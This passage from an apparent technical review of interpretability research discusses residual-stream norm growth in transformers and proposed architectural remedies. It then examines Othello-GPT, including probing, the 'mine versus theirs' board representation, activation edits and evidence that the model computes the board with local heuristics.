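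So deletion is possible despite LayerNorm, at least in a small model. The erased head seems to carry mainly information about position, and its output hardly depends on the text. The case therefore fits Heimersheim and Turner's view better than it first appears, since they had argued that predictable content is what a model can cancel.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the existing stream on ten maths problems. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing existing content, a value near zero suggests that it is adding something new, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. The similarity was positive for a short stretch near the start, then negative for most of the first half of the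 network. It became positive around the middle, and the second half mostly strengthened existing features.

These are averages over many overlapping features, and a layer that erases one feature while writing another can look neutral. But they do address the correlation that Heimersheim and Turner inferred in GPT-2 XL but did not measure. Llama's later layers write partly in the stream's direction. Its earlier layers write partly in the opposite direction, yet the stream still grows there. For example, an output 30% as long as the stream, with a cosine of −0.1 to it, lengthens the stream by about 1.5%.

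### Growth as a defect of deep models

Csordás and colleagues think some growth in the residual stream's norm is unavoidable, since every sublayer adds to the stream. At the start of training, all sublayers write vectors of similar length, so later ones change the stream proportionally less because it is already longer. Training could compensate by enlarging the later weights, as seems to have happened in GPT-2 XL, but they argue that weight decay discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, the norm of each layer's output relative to the stream's stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then drops sharply and recovers only in the last few.

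This limits how far the 2023 explanation extends. New features overshadow old ones only if layers keep writing in proportion to the growing stream, which is roughly true of Llama's first half but not of most of its second half. Csordás and colleagues also did not find the locality that Turner had hoped for. When they hid one layer's output from one later layer at a time, few pairs of layers showed strong direct effects, and those pairs were not necessarily close together.

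They also found that skipping a whole layer in the second half affected the current prediction but barely changed the model's computations at later tokens. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. The model did not use more of its depth for harder maths problems or questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of depth across model sizes and training methods.

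Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-LN itself. Their argument concerns the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input. Because a layer adds $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ to $x$, this derivative is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$ grows. With a large enough $\sigma$, a layer passes its input on almost unchanged. Under the assumption that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, they derive

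$$\sigma_\ell^2 = \sigma_1^2\, \Theta\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". They conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

Their abstract describes the growth as exponential, which is stronger than the formula supports. Each step multiplies $\sigma^2$ by $1 + 1/\sigma$, adding about $\sigma$ to it. Ignoring constants, $\sigma$ grows by about a half per layer and the variance grows roughly quadratically with depth. Sustained exponential growth requires outputs that grow as fast as the stream. Heimersheim and Turner measured this growth in the outputs, but the independence assumption leaves it out.

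Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the LayerNorm output in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In a model with 130 million parameters, it reduced the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. At 7 billion parameters, the final training loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing deep layers also did more damage than it did without the scaling, which suggests those layers had become more useful.

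Later tests were less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without the scaling and used a tuned lens to see how early each one reached its final answer. At 360 million parameters the scaling reduced the loss on unseen text from 2.18 to 2.16, but at 1.7 billion it raised the loss from 1.96 to 1.97. The larger scaled model did better than the ordinary model on synthetic reasoning tasks and worse on maths word problems. It also reached its best performance at an earlier layer, the opposite of what the scaling is meant to do. Models that they had trained by gradually inserting new middle layers kept improving up to the last layer. How a model is trained therefore also affects how it uses its depth, and norm growth is unlikely to be the whole cause.

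*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared methods in much deeper networks. LayerNorm Scaling began to degrade beyond 96 layers, whereas plain pre-LN improved up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512.

### New residual connections in 2025 and 2026

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) starts from nearly the same reasoning as the 2023 post. It argues that to overwrite what is in the stream, a layer must write a vector about as long as the whole accumulated stream. It attributes the large outputs mainly to LayerNorm's learned scaling, which gets around weight decay. Heimersheim and Turner added the same point to their post as a correction.

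Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, also assume that a layer has no access to the stream's norm, but they treat the result as a flaw to remove. They argue that a layer can learn the typical norm at its depth, but its output will be too large for tokens with a small norm and too small for those with a large one. They first tried multiplying each layer's output by the current norm. Because the outputs pointed partly along the stream, the gains compounded from layer to layer and the norm grew exponentially. Heimersheim and Turner had first suspected this runaway process in GPT-2 XL, then ruled it out.

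Their final design stores the norm separately from the direction. It removes the part of each output that points along the stream and fixes the size of the rest relative to the stream. In one comparison, the norm was about 120 times smaller than in the ordinary model. Training loss was lower at every depth from 18 to 40 layers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40.

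Attention Residuals, from the team behind the Kimi models, replace the plain sum altogether. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the team's target was "dilution", the shrinking share of any one layer in a growing stream. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), layer $l$ reads

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i ,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are earlier layers' outputs, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and add up to 1. The model computes these weights from normalised outputs, so a long vector does not win attention merely by being long. A layer can thus give an old output almost no weight, and a later layer can still read it in full. If norm growth in GPT-2 XL is a crude way of forgetting, this is a more selective one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a version for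 an 80-billion-parameter model that combines the outputs of every four layers to save memory.

A gentler change appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which divides the accumulated sum of $n$ sublayer outputs by $\sqrt{n}$. Written as an update, this is

$$x_n = \sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\; x_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\, h_n ,$$

where $h_n$ is the new output. At the twelfth sublayer the old stream is multiplied by 0.957, the same factor that a reader of the 2023 post had proposed for an experiment. The reader's version would have left new outputs at full size, so old ones would fade. Beam's shrinks old and new together and preserves their proportions. Since LayerNorm ignores overall size, the sublayers read essentially the same input as they would from the plain sum. The change keeps the numbers within a manageable range and does not test whether fading is useful.

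*SiameseNorm* (2026) includes an experiment closer to that question. Enlarging the initial stream from a norm of about 2 to about 45 flattened the growth in the early layers but raised perplexity by 0.4. This shows that some ways of suppressing growth can make a pre-LN model somewhat less accurate, but not that growth itself is beneficial, because a larger initial stream also weakens everything the first layers write.

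## A model with a known answer: Othello-GPT and linear representations

Claims about what a language model represents are hard to check, because nobody can list everything its residual stream should contain at a given token. In a board game, however, the moves so far determine the position exactly, so a short program can label every activation with the correct position. The rules also determine which moves would be legal in any altered position, so a researcher who edits the model's representation of the board knows in advance how the output should change.

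In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and all trapped discs change colour. Because one move can flip discs far away and the same disc can flip many times, the position is hard to work out from a list of moves.

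### The apparent counterexample

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The model saw only sequences of these tokens, never a board or a rule. Its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this accuracy, because a model retrained without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

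They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of 20.4% even at the best layer, while a probe with one hidden layer of non-linear units reached 1.7%. The same kind of non-linear probe had errors above 25% on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

The linear probe's error of 20.4% shows that it had learned almost nothing about colour. Always guessing "empty" gives an error of 47%, so about 47% of the squares are occupied. A probe that recognised empty squares perfectly but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or 23.5% of all squares.

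Li and colleagues also showed that the model uses the information the non-linear probe finds. They chose a square to change, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth on. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting missing and wrongly included moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

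These results seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. The model evidently stored the board and used it, yet no direction in activation space gave the colour of a disc. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, that the probe was computing the board from simpler features that the model stored linearly. Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear.

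### Mine and theirs

Neel Nanda found the simpler features by looking at individual neurons. Some fired on every other move, but on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 white. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the mover's own.

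This suggested that the model stores discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white. It predicts both players' moves, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. Storing "mine" and "theirs" therefore lets the model use the same computation on every turn.

To see why a linear probe for colour then fails, let $o$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour $c$, with $+1$ for black, is the product of the two:

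| To move | Disc belongs to | $t$ | $o$ | $c = o \cdot t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mover | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mover | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the model stores both $o$ and $t$ linearly. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum $\alpha o + \beta t + \delta$, which would have to be positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. Adding the two black cases cancels $o$ and $t$ and gives $2\delta > 0$, but adding the two white cases gives $2\delta < 0$, so no choice of weights works. A non-linear probe can compute $|o + t| - 1$, which gives the right colour in all four rows and needs only two hidden units. Nanda suspected that Li's probe had learned something like this.

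Nanda's post tested the idea by training separate linear probes on odd and even moves, using four million games and the residual stream after layer 6. Each probe was almost perfectly accurate. The probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's once Nanda swapped "mine" and "theirs", though less well in the corners, and the two probes' colour directions were nearly opposite. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the model behaved oddly. At the first move the residual stream was about 20 times as long as at any other, similar to what happens at the start token in GPT-2. Leaving out these moves made the task somewhat easier than Li's, but it cannot explain the gap between 20% error and almost none.

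### Editing the board with one direction

If the model uses the "mine minus theirs" direction $w$ for a square, changing the activation along it should change who owns the disc. With $w$ scaled to length 1, Nanda's edit was

$$x' = x - (1 + s)(w \cdot x)\, w ,$$

which turns the coordinate $w \cdot x$ into $-s$ times its old value. In the first attempt, after layer 4 and with $s = 1$, the model's predictions changed roughly as the new board required.

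Later attempts gave less clean results. They depended on the scale $s$, for which Nanda tried values up to 16. One edit did not really work after layer 4 but succeeded after layer 3, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect. Moves that an edit made legal usually stayed less likely than moves that were already legal. In an unedited game, legal moves have a log probability of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. An edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 makes it about 1,100 times more likely, but still only about a seventh as likely as an ordinary legal move. Nanda called the interventions the weakest part of the investigation because they were a handful of case studies, not a systematic test.

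In September 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested linear edits systematically by repeating Li's experiment on 1,000 positions. It added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream instead of using gradient descent. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for Li's method and 2.72 with no edit. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, theirs or empty rose in accuracy from 90.9% at the earliest layer probed to 99.6% near the end. The linear probe for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%.

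These edits were simpler than Li's, but the paper reports that they have to be made at a sufficient number of layers, whereas a single edit at one layer had worked in some of Nanda's examples. Information from before the edit may remain in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it, or the model may partly undo the edit. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundant copies of information.

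### What readers took from the result

Nanda called the finding "moderate evidence" that models store features linearly. The prediction that the features would be linear was risky, since the original experiments had pointed the other way. A newsletter from Apart, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, took a similar view in April. It described Li's result as "poised to flip our understanding of features" and expressed relief that a simple change of description had preserved the linear hypothesis.

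However, if researchers may redefine the features whenever a linear probe fails, no failed probe can refute the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem with an example from physics. If a model computes gravity and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects, that neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. In Othello-GPT, there is independent evidence for the redefined features, because "mine" and "theirs" follow from the symmetry of the game, appear in individual neurons, and can be edited successfully. Few features in a language model allow all of these checks.

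The other debate concerned world models, meaning internal representations of the process that produces the data. Li and colleagues had also trained a model on championship games, and its board state was much harder to recover. Even the best non-linear probe had an error of 9.4%. A commenter proposed training a model on legal moves first, then freezing it to preserve its good world model and adding layers that learn to win. Nanda replied that the added layers might ignore the world model if simpler heuristics were enough.

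The pseudonymous writer gwern went further, arguing that a perfectly trained player would keep only what affects the result. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the best player would learn to press it and learn nothing else about Othello. Alex Turner doubted that this limit is very relevant to real systems. Training usually stops well short of it, and networks with different internals can play the same optimal moves, so the outcome depends on which solutions training tends to find. gwern agreed that most large models would retain much of their world knowledge, but expected smaller models distilled from them for one purpose to lose it.

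gwern also cited the championship model as a case where a better player had already discarded much of the board. It is poor evidence for this. The model learned to imitate human moves and never received a reward for winning. It also had only about 112,000 games to learn from, against 20 million for the other model, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Too little data would explain its weak board representation just as well.

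Another reader questioned whether world models are fundamentally different from statistics, since a large enough table of word sequences could in principle imitate any text. Nanda answered that an algorithm, unlike a lookup table, generalises to new cases, but was cautious about extending the Othello-GPT result to language. The board takes up about 128 of the model's 512 dimensions, which is worthwhile only because the model just has to predict legal moves. A language model has many other uses for that space and might use rougher shortcuts instead.

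### Linear features outside the game

Two further posts that spring addressed linearity in other networks. On 24 April, Beren Millidge argued in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* that the representations inside neural networks are nearly linear despite the non-linear functions between them. If so, researchers who found the right directions could combine and control a model's concepts with simple vector arithmetic. Othello-GPT supports this claim as it applies to how a model stores information. But no purely linear map can work out the board, because whether a disc flips depends on the combination of discs along a line.

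*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, posted on 3 May by Wes Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, looked for more than 100 features, including the language of the text, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, each limited to reading a small number $k$ of neurons. Varying $k$ shows how widely a feature is spread. With $k = 1$, a probe can succeed only if a single neuron tracks the feature. Early layers tended to spread features over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context.

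This is evidence that many meaningful features in real language models are linearly readable. It cannot show that most are, because linear probes find only linearly readable features and researchers choose in advance which features to look for. The Othello case suggests that this choice can mislead, since a researcher who looked only for black and white would have missed a nearly perfect linear representation.

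### How the model computes the board

There is now good evidence that the board is linearly decodable and that the model uses it. Whether the model computes the board with a compact, general algorithm is a separate question. A programmer would start from the opening position and update the board after each move. The model cannot take 60 such steps in sequence, because it has only eight layers of computation for each prediction.

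Nanda and colleagues worked out how the model computes which squares are empty. A square is empty if nobody has played on it, so the first attention layer only has to pass along which moves have occurred. For a played square, its heads write a vector that points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe applied right after this layer can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting that direction changes its predictions. This edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a less complete correction than editing ownership directly.

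They also found that the model doesn't rely only on its board representation to predict legal moves. From about move 30, a logit lens often shows all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes first recover the whole board. This is still true when the probes only have to recover the squares that make those moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are playable, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still works in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model may use simpler rules for a first guess and the board representation to refine it.

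Later in his project, Nanda found that the layer 5 neuron's input weights mostly match the pattern "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine". These squares lie on one diagonal, so the neuron detects one way C0 can be a legal move. The probe's directions account for 64% of the input weights, so the neuron may have other functions too. Readers could soon browse many such neurons in Apart Research's *OthelloScope*, a tool whose planned features included the positions that activate each neuron most. A team built it at a hackathon that *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* had announced for 14 to 16 April 2023, about two weeks after Nanda's post.

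*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), a July 2024 report on a project from Nanda's MATS programme, gave a more detailed account. It found that the model computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in the first layer detects whether B4 is occupied and suppresses a neuron in the next layer if it is not. Other neurons, in the middle and late layers, respond to arrangements that make a particular move legal. Some neurons fire at certain stages of the game regardless of the moves played, perhaps because some moves are more common early or late. The team could not rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the model uses a collection of heuristics.

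Later work has made this picture more plausible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules of the game. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studied a model for a six-by-six board and broke its activations down into sparse features. For more than 70% of these features, a single decision tree fully explained when the feature was active. Another 13 to 20% lacked a suitable description in terms of the board. A bag of heuristics should produce readable local rules, but a compact algorithm could also contain many neurons that each follow a simple rule.

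Results from smaller models are another reason not to infer an algorithm from a successful probe. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found linearly encoded board information even in an Othello model with one layer and one attention head, which has almost no room for a sequence of updates. Their interventions showed that the models use this information, but only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

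Sparse autoencoders look for features without using labels. *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT* (2024) compared them with supervised linear probes, which can find 180 features, such as a particular square being empty or holding the mover's disc. The autoencoder had accurate detectors for only nine of them. Since the probes find the rest, the autoencoder's failure is not evidence against a linear representation of the board. One likely cause of the failure is that every square is always in one of three states, so about 60 board features are active at once, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active. Sparse autoencoders may also miss features in language models, where researchers have no complete list to check against.

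Later work has broadened the evidence that models trained on Othello represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger support for a world model than the earlier experiments. It shows that the finding does not depend on one architecture, but different models could still compute the same board features with different collections of shortcuts.

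*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses a model's outputs to test whether its world model is coherent. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow exactly the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different positions should be distinguishable. The Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests and the one trained on championship games did not, even though both nearly always predict legal moves. Heuristics can therefore add up to a coherent model of the game if training covers enough positions. For Othello-GPT, the evidence so far favours the view that it tracks the board accurately but computes it with many local rules rather than compactly.
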